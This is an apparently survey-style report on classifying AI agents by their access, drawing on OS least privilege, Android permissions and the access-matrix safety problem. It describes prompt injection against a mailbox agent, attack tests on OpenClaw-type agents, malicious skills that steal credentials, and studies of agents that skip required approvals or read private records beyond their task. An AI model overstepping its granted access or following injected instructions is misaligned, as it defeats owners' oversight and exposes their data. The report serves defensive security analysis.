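Disclosure laws cover more channels but require less. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the start of this duty. California's bot law, passed in 2018, forbids misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a consumer clearly asks, and it sets stricter duties for regulated professions in high-risk dealings.

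The email to Pike would have satisfied all three disclosure laws, since it carried a notice and sold nothing. Pike objected to getting the message at all. Of the rules above, only the FCC's consent requirement addresses that, and it applies to calls, not email.

### Approval before sending

Willison blames the AI Village emails on a lack of human review. Review would probably have stopped the email to Pike, if the reviewer had asked whether a stranger would want it. A reviewer is less likely to catch a false claim like the one about Heifer International, because the draft would have looked plausible to anyone who had not seen the charity's refusal.

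Review also becomes harder as the number of messages grows. At 30 seconds each, 157 drafts take nearly 80 minutes, and a person who has approved the first 100 is unlikely to read the rest as carefully. An owner could instead approve only the first message to each new recipient, so that C could keep answering the conference organisers but would need approval to write to anyone new.

A person who reviews an agent's messages before they go out also works for the sender. In one experiment, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum to argue with users who did not know they were talking to an AI. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it, but reading the comments did not give them the users' consent.

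There is little evidence on how often user approval catches bad messages, and products are making approval optional. In August 2026, users became able to let Claude send, reply to and forward Gmail messages without their approval, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026).

### Drafting without sending

An agent that can write drafts but can't send them belongs between configurations B and C. It changes the mailbox, so it would still fall under constrained write in NIST's grid, as C does. But the owner can delete a draft before any outsider sees it, so writing one is reversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense.

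If the owner sends every draft without reading it, drafting is no safer than careless approval. But the two still differ if a setting changes or an attacker takes over the agent. Turning off approvals lets C send mail immediately, while a drafting agent still has no tool for sending.

Whether a drafting tool keeps an agent from sending messages depends on the credential behind the tool. Google's permission for writing drafts through the Gmail API also allows sending them, so only the tool prevents sending. If the agent had a shell that could read the token, it could send the drafts itself. The owner also has to check for other tools that can send a message, such as one that sends calendar invitations, as in Anthropic's example.

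## What do operating-system privileges and phone permissions teach about access classes for agents?

An email-drafting agent whose Gmail permission also lets it send messages has more access than its task requires. Operating-system designers have dealt with such mismatches since people began sharing computers, and phone makers have since they began allowing other companies' apps. Their solutions are the closest precedents for classifying agents by access, and researchers have measured how well some of them work.

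### User accounts and least privilege

On a shared computer, each person has a user account, and the operating system checks that account's rights before opening a file. An administrator account, called root on Unix systems, can bypass most of these checks. The checks work only if ordinary programs can't switch them off.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explain how hardware prevents that. The processor has a privileged state that is either on or off. The *supervisor*, the core of the operating system, runs with it on and sets the range of memory that each other program can use. An ordinary program can turn the privileged state on only by handing control to the supervisor in the same step, at an entry point the supervisor's developers planned. The program can therefore request a service, but the supervisor decides whether to provide it.

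Saltzer and Schroeder also list eight design principles, of which four bear directly on agents:

- **Least privilege:** every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody notices. A mistake in a list of forbidden actions can go unnoticed.
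- **Complete mediation:** the system checks every access to every object.
- **Psychological acceptability:** protection should be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

User accounts apply least privilege to people but not to the programs they run. On a laptop, every program the owner starts normally gets all the owner's rights, and a computer-use agent inherits this ambient authority. Configuration D of the mailbox agent can therefore delete the travel budget, as could any game the owner started.

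Some programs need more rights than the person using them. On Unix, a *setuid* program can run with the rights of the program's owner, so it can, for example, record its use in a file that users can't edit. In *How To Write a Setuid Program*, Bishop (1987) ranks these among the hardest programs to write because they deliberately get around the system's protection. An assistant that serves every employee through one company-wide payroll account has a similar problem, because its developer has to make sure that nobody can do more through the assistant than they could do themselves.

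### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes how such a program went wrong at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers:

1. The company gave its compiler, a program that translates code for the machine, permission to write in the compiler's home folder, so that it could save usage statistics there.
2. Anyone running the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.
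3. A user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write in the folder and agreed.
5. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

Hardy calls the compiler a *confused deputy*. It had authority from both the company and the user, but no way to specify which it was using for a particular request.

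Prompt injection follows the same pattern. Suppose a stranger sends configuration C an email with hidden instructions to forward the owner's latest bank statement.

| | Tymshare | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deputy | The compiler | Configuration C |
| Deputy's authority | Permission to write in its home folder | A token for reading and sending the owner's mail |
| Outsider's input | The name of the billing file | Hidden instructions in an email |
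| Check | The operating system confirms the compiler's permission | The mail service confirms the token |
| Result | The company loses its billing records | The stranger gets the bank statement |

In both cases the check works as designed. It confirms that the deputy is allowed to perform the action, but not whose request the deputy is carrying out.

Hardy's colleagues first added a way for the compiler to choose which authority to use. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the change did not extend easily to things other than files. Hardy preferred *capabilities*, unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and prove that the holder may use it. (This text calls them tickets because it uses "capability" for a model's skills.) The compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would hand over a ticket for the output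 file. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it by typing its name.

Tickets would protect C only partly. If C's only way to send mail were a ticket for replying to the conference organisers, it could not forward the bank statement to a stranger. But if the owner asked C to send some statements to an accountant, C would need tickets for both the statements and the accountant's address, and hostile text could still make it send the wrong statements. The compiler's code determined what it did with a file, and the user chose only which file. A model also chooses the action, and text from anyone can influence that choice. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, can block some attacks that a ticket would allow.

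### Permission classes on phones

Android applies least privilege to each app. Every app gets its own low-privilege user account and can initially open only its own files, as Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) explain in *Android Permissions Demystified*. Most other resources require a permission, which the developer must list in a file called a *manifest*. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions in three classes: normal, dangerous and signature/system. Later versions added a separate route, called *special access*, for a few powerful permissions.

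The last column below suggests what might belong in each class for a mailbox agent.

| Class | Android example | How an app gets it | Possible agent equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Changing the wallpaper | Automatically at installation | Looking up an exchange rate |
| Dangerous | Reading contacts, sending text messages | The user approves a prompt | Reading the mailbox, writing to someone new |
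| Special access | Managing all files | The user turns it on in a separate settings page | Running commands outside the sandbox |
| Signature | Deleting other apps | The app carries a trusted certificate, usually the phone manufacturer's | Changing the agent's own permissions |

The signature class is useful because no prompt can grant it, so an app can't obtain it by persuading the user. An agent's own permissions belong in that class for the same reason.

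Android assigns a class to a function regardless of the details of the call. Permission to send text messages covers both a greeting to a friend and an advertisement to everyone in the address book. Agents need finer rules, such as the argument checks tested in *ToolFence*, because the risk of their actions often depends on these details.

Until 2015, Android users saw an app's permissions at installation and had to accept all of them or cancel. Android 6.0 moved dangerous permissions to a prompt that appears when the app first needs them. iPhones already asked at first use, such as before an app could read the user's location or contacts. Apple also reviewed apps before admitting them to its store, which Google did not do when Felt, Ha and colleagues' *Android Permissions* (2012) was published. Both systems later added one-time approval.

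### What studies of phone permissions found

Developers often requested permissions their apps didn't need. Felt, Chin and colleagues built a tool called Stowaway to measure this. They modified Android to record every permission check, ran thousands of test calls to find out which functions triggered a check, and used the results to work out from each app's code which permissions it could need. Of 900 apps, 323 (36%) requested more than that. The researchers also checked a separate sample of 40 apps by hand. Stowaway had flagged 18 of them, and 17 of those did have extra permissions.

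Among the apps whose code Stowaway could fully analyse, 56% of those with extra permissions had just one. Felt and colleagues attribute much of the excess to developers' confusion, since Android's documentation listed the permissions for 78 functions but their tests found 1,259 that needed one. Some developers also requested permissions for work that another app did for them. For example, 81% of the apps that requested the camera unnecessarily opened the phone's own camera app. Developers also had an incentive to request too many permissions, because an update that requested new ones would not install automatically.

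Most users ignored or misunderstood permission requests. Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. In both groups, 17% looked at the permissions for an installation, and 42% of the observed users did not know the list existed. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions allowed.

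The mistakes people made about permissions matter for agents. Of the people who saw the permission for reading text messages, 39% thought it also covered email. About a third thought permission to place phone calls would let an app charge their credit card, probably because Android listed it under "Services that cost you money". Three people in the laboratory study volunteered that they used to read the requests but had stopped. Still, 20% could describe a specific time when permissions had made them cancel an installation, so the warnings were of some use to a minority.

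Asking for permission at first use improves the timing, but the user's answer may not suit later uses. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, gave 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million permission requests. For 75% of the requests, the user had no visible sign that the app was running. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Participants would have blocked 149 of these 423 requests (35%), most often because they thought the app didn't need the data for what it was doing. Thirty of the 36 participants wanted to block at least one request.

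These are stated preferences, and people did not have to live with the consequences. An earlier system that let users withhold data from apps broke a third of the apps tested. Asking users every time would also have been impractical, because apps requested the 12 most sensitive permissions 213 times an hour for the average user. Wijesekera and colleagues wanted a system that asked only when a request was likely to surprise the user.

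### Approval fatigue with agents

The prompt fatigue that South and colleagues describe is also called *approval fatigue*. Android apps asked for an average of four permissions at installation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reports that a coding agent can ask hundreds of times in one session. It analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these cases the user had let the agent proceed automatically, and in 31 the prompt had too little information for a sensible decision, with some cases involving both. For example, a prompt to run a set-up script named the script but did not show its contents, so approving it allowed whatever code the script contained.

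*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that they were careless, because careful users would also approve most prompts if most were reasonable. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to know what share of the approved requests were harmful and whether that share rose during a session.

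Experienced users may be supervising agents less by approving each action and more by watching and interrupting. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than newer users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching and interrupting can work for file edits that the user can undo, but it works badly for emails, which are usually sent before anyone can react.

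Another option is to have a second model review requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the user's instructions were ambiguous. The paper compares this kind of review with approval of each action and with rules that users write in advance.

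*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review they could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission. Its agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. This violates complete mediation, because the user's choice in chat mode did not limit agent mode's use of the same account.

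In walkthroughs from May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot sometimes ran a tool set to "Needs approval" without asking. For example, the chatbot created an email draft and then explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, gave users no way within the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Both products may have changed since. Of the 21 academic designs that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

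### Treating the model as an untrusted user

Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, propose moving protection out of the model and into the program around it, the harness. In their analogy, the model is an untrusted user, the harness is the supervisor, tools are the services that programs request from an operating system, and the model's prompt is memory. The harness should enforce its limits even if an attacker fully controls the model, just as an operating system should stay secure when a user is tricked.

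They tested this on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run on their own machines, and three related systems. IronClaw emphasises security, Nanobot is designed to have little code, and NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a protective container. The researchers installed each system on a virtual machine and tried 16 attacks, resetting the machine before each attack. Some came through malicious *skills* (add-on packages of instructions and sometimes programs), and others from a person who could message the agent. A monitor in the operating system recorded what happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

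| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | Nanobot | IronClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over tools and commands | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Separation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on outside contact | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Protection of logs | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
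| **Successful attacks** | **16 of 16** | **11 of 16** | **7 of 15** | **7 of 12** |

The totals exclude attacks that required a feature the agent lacked. Sandboxing made the clearest difference, stopping most or all of the attacks aimed at it in the three agents that used it. All four agents let one user extract another's secrets and sent messages to outsiders at an attacker's request. None kept the outputs of different tools apart, so text from one tool could affect what the agent did with the next. An operating system prevents similar interference between programs by giving each its own memory.

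These results came from an open model, Qwen3.5. With GPT-5.5 and the same attacks, the number that succeeded fell from 7 to 6 for IronClaw and from 16 to 5 for OpenClaw. Pirch and colleagues did not rework the OpenClaw attacks for GPT-5.5, so a determined attacker might have done better. Even so, the choice of model mattered a great deal for OpenClaw, which had the fewest protections. Pirch and colleagues are right that refusals are a poor substitute for enforced limits, since GPT-5.5 still carried out half of the applicable attacks on IronClaw.

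### Permission manifests for agent tools

Android has one permission system for all apps, whereas MCP leaves authorisation to each server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) explains that some servers never check authorisation, and many check it once and then reuse the approval regardless of which agent is calling. A second agent could therefore use access that the owner approved for the first, which makes the server a confused deputy.

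The tools themselves are often too broad. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) counts more than 90 tools in GitHub's official server, including some that delete files, and finds that most programs connecting to such servers offer no easy way to select a safe subset. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, one common type of GitHub token lets an agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the token's owner can access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats, gives the example of an email summariser that can also send and delete mail.

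*AgentBound* (2025) applies Android's solution to MCP servers. Each server gets a manifest that lists the resources it may use, such as files, the network or the shell, and a separate program enforces the list. A tool generates the manifests automatically to spare developers the work. For 48 servers that also had manifests written by people, the generated manifest was identical in 28 cases (58%). A missing permission breaks the server, and someone will probably notice, but an unnecessary one gives the server more access than it needs, which is the problem Stowaway found in apps.

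Even an accurate manifest may be too coarse. When *AgentBound* used Android's own list of permissions to produce manifests for MCP servers, 90.5% of the manifests included internet access. A permission that almost every tool has does little to distinguish a safe tool from a dangerous one. A list of the sites each tool may contact would be more informative.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Manifests suit tools better than agents. Stowaway could estimate an app's needs by inspecting the app's code. An agent has no equivalent code, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the model as something that "represents all possible programs at once". Pirch and colleagues point out that even the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the prompt. A reviewer can establish that a mail tool only sends mail, but cannot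 predict from C's components whom C will write to.

An agent's needs also vary more than an app's. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) contrasts phone apps, which have well-defined uses, with MCP tools, which connect agents to whatever resources a request calls for. C might need to write to a conference organiser on Monday and a plumber on Tuesday. If its owner grants everything C could need in a year, C can write to almost anyone. Granting permissions for each task limits C's access more, but somebody has to work out what the task requires, and they may grant too little or too much.

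Like agents, apps can vary in their behaviour. They can download new content and act differently depending on when they run, and Wijesekera and colleagues found that the same app could make both welcome and unwelcome uses of the same permission. The problem is much worse with agents because a stranger can change their behaviour by sending them text. Phones also rely on keeping apps apart, which offers little protection once one agent can use several of them.

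The parts of the older systems that carry over best include refusing access by default, enforcing limits outside the model, giving the agent its own account and ensuring that no prompt can grant certain permissions. These measures do not depend on predicting behaviour. The studies of Android users also suggest saving prompts for a few decisions the user can understand, such as whether C may write to someone new.

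## Does an access class stay accurate while the agent works?

Each time the owner of configuration C lets it write to someone new, C's access changes, and the class assigned that morning may no longer fit. *Declared access* is the access an operator believes an agent has. *Effective access* is the access the agent actually has, including everything it can reach from its starting point. Effective access resembles the reachable capabilities that Sharkey and colleagues describe, but leaves out the model's skill. Declared and effective access can match when an agent starts work and differ an hour later, even if nobody attacks the agent and every permission check works.

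### How the gap opens in ordinary use

| Event | What the agent gains |
|---|---|
| It installs a package | Any function in the package's code, and in other packages that code depends on |
| Someone connects a tool server | Every tool on the server, including tools its developer adds later |
| It writes a script and keeps it | A new tool that is on nobody's list |
| It opens an account | A place to act and store things after the session ends |
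| The owner approves a request | The approved action, sometimes in later sessions too |
| It hands work to another agent | Whatever that agent can reach, if the agent does as it asks |
| It leaves a file for later | Influence over a session that may have different access |

Approvals can last longer than the owner intended. In Claude Code, choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves a rule for every later session in the same repository, while approval for file edits ends with the session, according to Anthropic. Choosing it for a chained command can save up to five rules. If a saved rule lets the agent run a script it can also edit, such as a project's tests, the rule also covers any code the agent later writes there.

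*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, uses the term "privilege drift" for when a permission granted for one purpose comes to cover another. Agents that start afresh each time avoid this because their permissions reset.

Most coding agents accept add-ons. *Harness Engineering* (2026) examined the source code of eleven and found that nine load skills and eight connect to MCP servers. Installing one Claude Code plugin can add several kinds of access, because a plugin can bundle skills, sub-agents, tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points (*@skills*, 2026). Some agents also make their own tools. According to *EVOMAL* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands can all keep a lasting library of scripts they have written.

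An agent can gain access through files or accounts left by another agent, even if the two never interact. In the UK tests, for example, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. An operator can also be wrong about an agent's access from the start. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, test environments the company had classed as offline turned out not to be, and its agents reached another company's systems.

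### The access matrix

Operating-system researchers studied a general form of this problem fifty years ago. They described a computer's permissions as an *access matrix*, a table with a row for each *subject* (a user or program that can act) and a column for each *object* (anything a subject can have rights over). Each cell lists the rights that subject has over that object. Part of the matrix for the mailbox agent might look like this:

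| | Mailbox | Web search | Documents folder | C's settings file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration C | read, send | use | none | none |
| Owner's user account | read, send | use | read, write | write |

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for changing the matrix. Each rule, or *command*, checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed series of basic operations. These can enter or delete a right and create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might let the owner's account enter "read" in C's cell for the documents folder because the account can write to that folder.

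A right *leaks* when a command adds it to a matrix cell that did not have it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, could leak a particular right. Leaks aren't necessarily bad, since sharing a file causes one. An analyst therefore leaves out subjects trusted not to give the right away and asks whether the others could leak it.

An analysis that leaves out the owner, the obvious subject to exclude, may understate the access an agent can get. The agent can ask its owner for more access, and the studies of approval prompts suggest that the owner may agree without much thought.

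### Why no general procedure can answer the safety question

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer the safety question correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. They did this by making a protection system imitate a *Turing machine*, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Computer scientists already knew that no procedure can determine, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. The imitation works as follows:

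1. Each tape cell the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, held by the subject for the cell the machine is reading.
3. Each of the machine's rules becomes one or two commands, which check for the old symbol and state, delete them and enter the new ones.
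4. When the machine moves past the last cell it has visited, a command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the final state enters the matrix only if the machine reaches that state. A procedure that could always predict leaks could therefore also predict whether any Turing machine halts, which no procedure can do.

Forbidding the deletion of rights doesn't help. The question stays undecidable in such "monotonic" systems, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

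### Systems in which someone can check

The safety question has an answer in more restricted systems. If each command performs only one basic operation, a leak that can happen at all can happen within a limited number of steps:

maximum steps = g × (subjects + 1) × (objects + 1) + 1

Here g is the number of kinds of right, and subjects also count as objects. The matrix above has four kinds of right, two subjects and six objects, so the limit is 4 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 85 steps. A checker could in principle try every sequence up to that length. But Harrison and colleagues concede that such systems aren't very realistic, because even creating a file and making someone its owner takes two operations. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the 1976 paper's account of how hard this case is to compute.

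The question is also decidable if no command can create subjects or objects, because the matrix then has a fixed size and finitely many possible states. In a large system, however, there could be too many states to check in a practical amount of time.

The *take-grant model* is more practical. It represents rights as arrows in a graph and has four rules:

- **Take:** if X has the "take" right over Y, X can acquire any right Y has.
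- **Grant:** if X has the "grant" right over Y, X can give Y any right X has.
- **Create:** X can create a new object and choose its own rights over it.
- **Remove:** X can give up a right.

According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system of this kind in the same year as the undecidability proof, and checking it takes time proportional to its size. Checking is easy because the rules are fixed and a newly created object brings no new rights over existing ones. The check determines whether suitable paths of "take" and "grant" arrows connect someone who has a right to someone who might get it.

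Later models also made checking possible by barring a subject from having more rights than its creator and by limiting which types of subject can create which others. Agent designers can adopt the first restriction. In *AgentFactory* (2026), a lead agent gives each sub-agent only the tools relevant to its task. If the harness enforced that limit, delegating work could not widen access.

### What the proof means for agents

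It may still be possible to check a particular agent despite the proof. Harrison and colleagues say it only obliges people to consider restricted or individual cases. The proof also depends on a system that can keep creating subjects without limit, which no real laptop can do. An agent with a fixed list of narrow tools is usually simple enough to check by hand.

Nobody can write down the access matrix for an agent with a shell and open internet access. It would have to include every server the agent can contact, every password it might find and every stranger who might do as it asks. Installing software also adds new commands, so a check made beforehand doesn't cover the system as it is afterward.

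The matrix records rights but doesn't track the movement of information. If C emails a bank statement to a stranger, the stranger has the contents without gaining any right over the mailbox. A safety check would find no leak, although the owner's information has leaked in the everyday sense. The check also covers anything that could happen, however unlikely, so it doesn't estimate risk.

### Configuration C with two additions

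At the start, C can read the mailbox, send mail and search the web. Suppose two changes then happen for unrelated reasons. The owner approves a package source from which C can install extra tools, so that it can open an unusual attachment. Another program saves a reusable token in the documents folder, and anyone with the token can read and write files on the shared drive at the owner's workplace.

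Now suppose one package in the approved source contains a tool that runs commands under the owner's user account. What C can reach follows from applying the "take" rule until it adds nothing new:

1. C installs the package. It can now use the account's rights to read and write documents and to change C's own settings file.
2. C reads the token in the documents folder, which lets it read and write the shared drive.
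3. No further rights are available to C in this graph, but C can email the token to anyone, who can then use the drive as well.

| Additions | New rights C can reach | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3 |
| Token only | None, because C cannot open the folder | 3 |
| Package source only | Install packages, read documents, write documents, change its settings | 7 |
| Both | The four above, plus read and write the shared drive | 9 |

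An owner who checked the token before approving the package source would correctly conclude that the token made no difference to C. Approving the source would make that conclusion wrong, even though the token had not changed. Checking each addition separately is not enough, because its effect depends on what the agent can already reach.

The totals include only the rights in this small graph, and some rights matter much more than others. C might change its settings to add tools or switch off approvals. The owner may still think of C as a mail assistant, but it now belongs with D under full write access in NIST's grid.

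The result also depends on what the package source contains. If it held only file converters that could neither run commands nor open other files, C would gain only the right to install them, for a total of four. An owner who approves a package source therefore needs to know what its packages do.

### Tools that AI helps to make

Agents are making it much easier to produce new tools. Stein searched public tool server projects for traces of coding agents, such as a settings file for an agent or a change that lists Claude Code as co-author. The share of new servers with at least one trace in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. These figures include servers that people mostly wrote themselves, but they miss AI help that left no trace.

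This rise does not measure agents extending their own access, because when a developer asks an agent to write a server, then reviews and publishes it, the developer has decided about access. Tools that agents build for themselves during a task may never appear in a public registry, and Stein warns that monitoring public tools will stop being useful if agents come to rely on these self-built ones.

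Some research systems let agents extend themselves. In *CacheRouter* (2026), the system can build a new tool when existing ones can't complete a task, and keep it for reuse.

### What add-ons declare and what they can do

An operator might start with the author's description to learn what an add-on lets an agent do. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable these descriptions are for 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. A model read every file in each skill and inferred what the skill could do, and an agent then ran nearly all the skills in a sandbox. The study found evidence that half could run shell commands, about 31% could write files, 31% could contact outside servers, and 13% could read credentials.

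Skill authors can list the tools a skill uses, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header (12.7%) listed any. Of those 770 lists, 59% left out something the skill could do, and only 22% matched the skill's abilities. The format also has no way to declare that a skill reads credentials.

The Android apps in the Stowaway study tended to request too many permissions instead. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested. In at least one major agent, though, a skill's tool list only turns off approval prompts for the listed tools, so the skill can do more than its list covers and still work.

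Even an accurate description can go out of date. Of 2,871 skills that relied on outside packages, 99% did not fix the version of at least one package. That package's developer can therefore change what the skill does after the owner has checked it.

These results are a model's judgements, and Pandey and colleagues report no outside check of them. Three of the researchers work at Metano Labs, which built the scanner. In the sandbox, only about 8% of the skills used a shell, but a single run doesn't exercise everything a skill can do.

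### Malicious add-ons

Some developers deliberately hide what an add-on does. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, collected 98,380 skills from two registries and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was a calculator with hidden code that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. The registries removed all 157. These made up 0.16% of the collection, but the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that matched known warning signs, so they may have missed others.

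Automatic scanners produce much higher figures, flagging from 6% of skills on one marketplace to 46.8% on another as suspicious, according to *Context Matters* (2026). The paper concludes that either many skills are malicious or many of the flags are false alarms. The scanner figures are a poor guide to how common the threat is, and the confirmed cases are better evidence that it exists.

By 5 February 2026, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 (*Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Their publishers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings, so users could not rely on popularity to judge whether a skill was safe.

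### Agents that go beyond the task

An agent's access can exceed what its owner meant to allow even if nobody adds a tool. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has all the contact details it needs to draft a follow-up email, but also reads private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Each of the paper's 648 tasks has a way to finish within bounds and a tempting shortcut outside them, and none includes an attacker. The table covers five of the 13 models.

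| Model | Task completed | Went out of bounds | Completed within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The models that completed the most tasks also went out of bounds most often. This was usually avoidable, since at least one model completed 86% of the analysed tasks within bounds. Llama 4 Maverick's low rate of going out of bounds is not evidence of good judgement, because it completed so few tasks.

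These rates come from a stress test and do not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs went out of bounds. Qwen3.6 35B, which has the highest rate, was one of the two models they used for the trials, so the selection may have favoured tasks on which it tends to go out of bounds. The test included no models from OpenAI or Google.

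The agents in these tests had the tools for the forbidden actions from the start. A class based on those tools would have been accurate throughout, but one based on what the user intended the agent to do would have been too low. An operator should therefore record what the harness allows, even if the task needs much less.

### Keeping the class accurate

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Classify by the worst reachable state | The class stays correct if the analysis includes every route | Many useful agents end up in the top class |
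| Reclassify after each change | The class fits the agent's current access | Someone has to notice each change and check the whole set again |
| Make rights expire | Unused access does not build up | Renewals interrupt work, and copied data stays copied |
| Fix the tool list for a session | The class can hold until the session ends | The agent cannot add a tool it turns out to need |

Classifying an agent by its **worst reachable state** fully applies Stix and colleagues' advice to consider every action an affordance could enable. C would join D's class as soon as the owner approved the package source, before C had installed anything. Since half the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample could run a shell, any agent free to install from those marketplaces would join that class too. A careful agent would then have the same class as a reckless one with the same tools, and owners may stop paying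 attention to the top class if nearly every agent is in it.

Reclassifying an agent can be quick. Claude Code applies a changed permission rule from the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task. Checking which class the agent belongs in takes longer, because the check has to cover combinations of tools. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists dangerous combinations of individually safe tools among the ways self-evolving agents go wrong. Testing each new tool on its own doesn't solve this. The agent in *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) writes its own skills and accepts each one only after generated tests or sandbox checks, but a skill can pass those and still be dangerous alongside a mail tool.

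Pandey and colleagues suggest that marketplaces work out a skill's abilities from its files and attach the result to the version inspected. They have not tested this idea, which would spare owners some work, although each owner would still have to compare the skill with the agent's other tools.

**Expiring rights** shorten the time in which something can go wrong, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends them for tool access. But Harrison and colleagues count a right as leaked even if a command deletes it immediately, because a program can copy a file before then. If the shared-drive token expired after an hour, C could still copy the whole drive in that hour. Short expiry works best against access that everyone has forgotten, and is most disruptive in long unattended jobs.

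**Fixing the tool list** brings an agent closest to the systems in which checking is possible. *Always-On Agents* describes a stricter version, in which the user's request sets a limit on the agent's authority that can shrink during a session but never grow.

A fixed tool list also saves money. Providers can reuse their processing of the start of a prompt, where the tool list usually sits, so changing the list means processing the prompt again. *CacheRouter* avoids that expense by keeping new tools off the main model's list and reaching them by a separate route, so the agent's access grows while the list in the prompt stays the same. An operator who wants a fixed class therefore has to limit what the harness will run, not just what the model sees.

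Keeping the tool list fixed does little for D, which can write new tools in its shell, but it suits C. If C met an attachment it couldn't open, it would have to report the problem and stop. The owner could then install one converter, check it against C's other tools and start a new session. This would take a few minutes if the owner was at the laptop, but at night the attachment would wait until morning.
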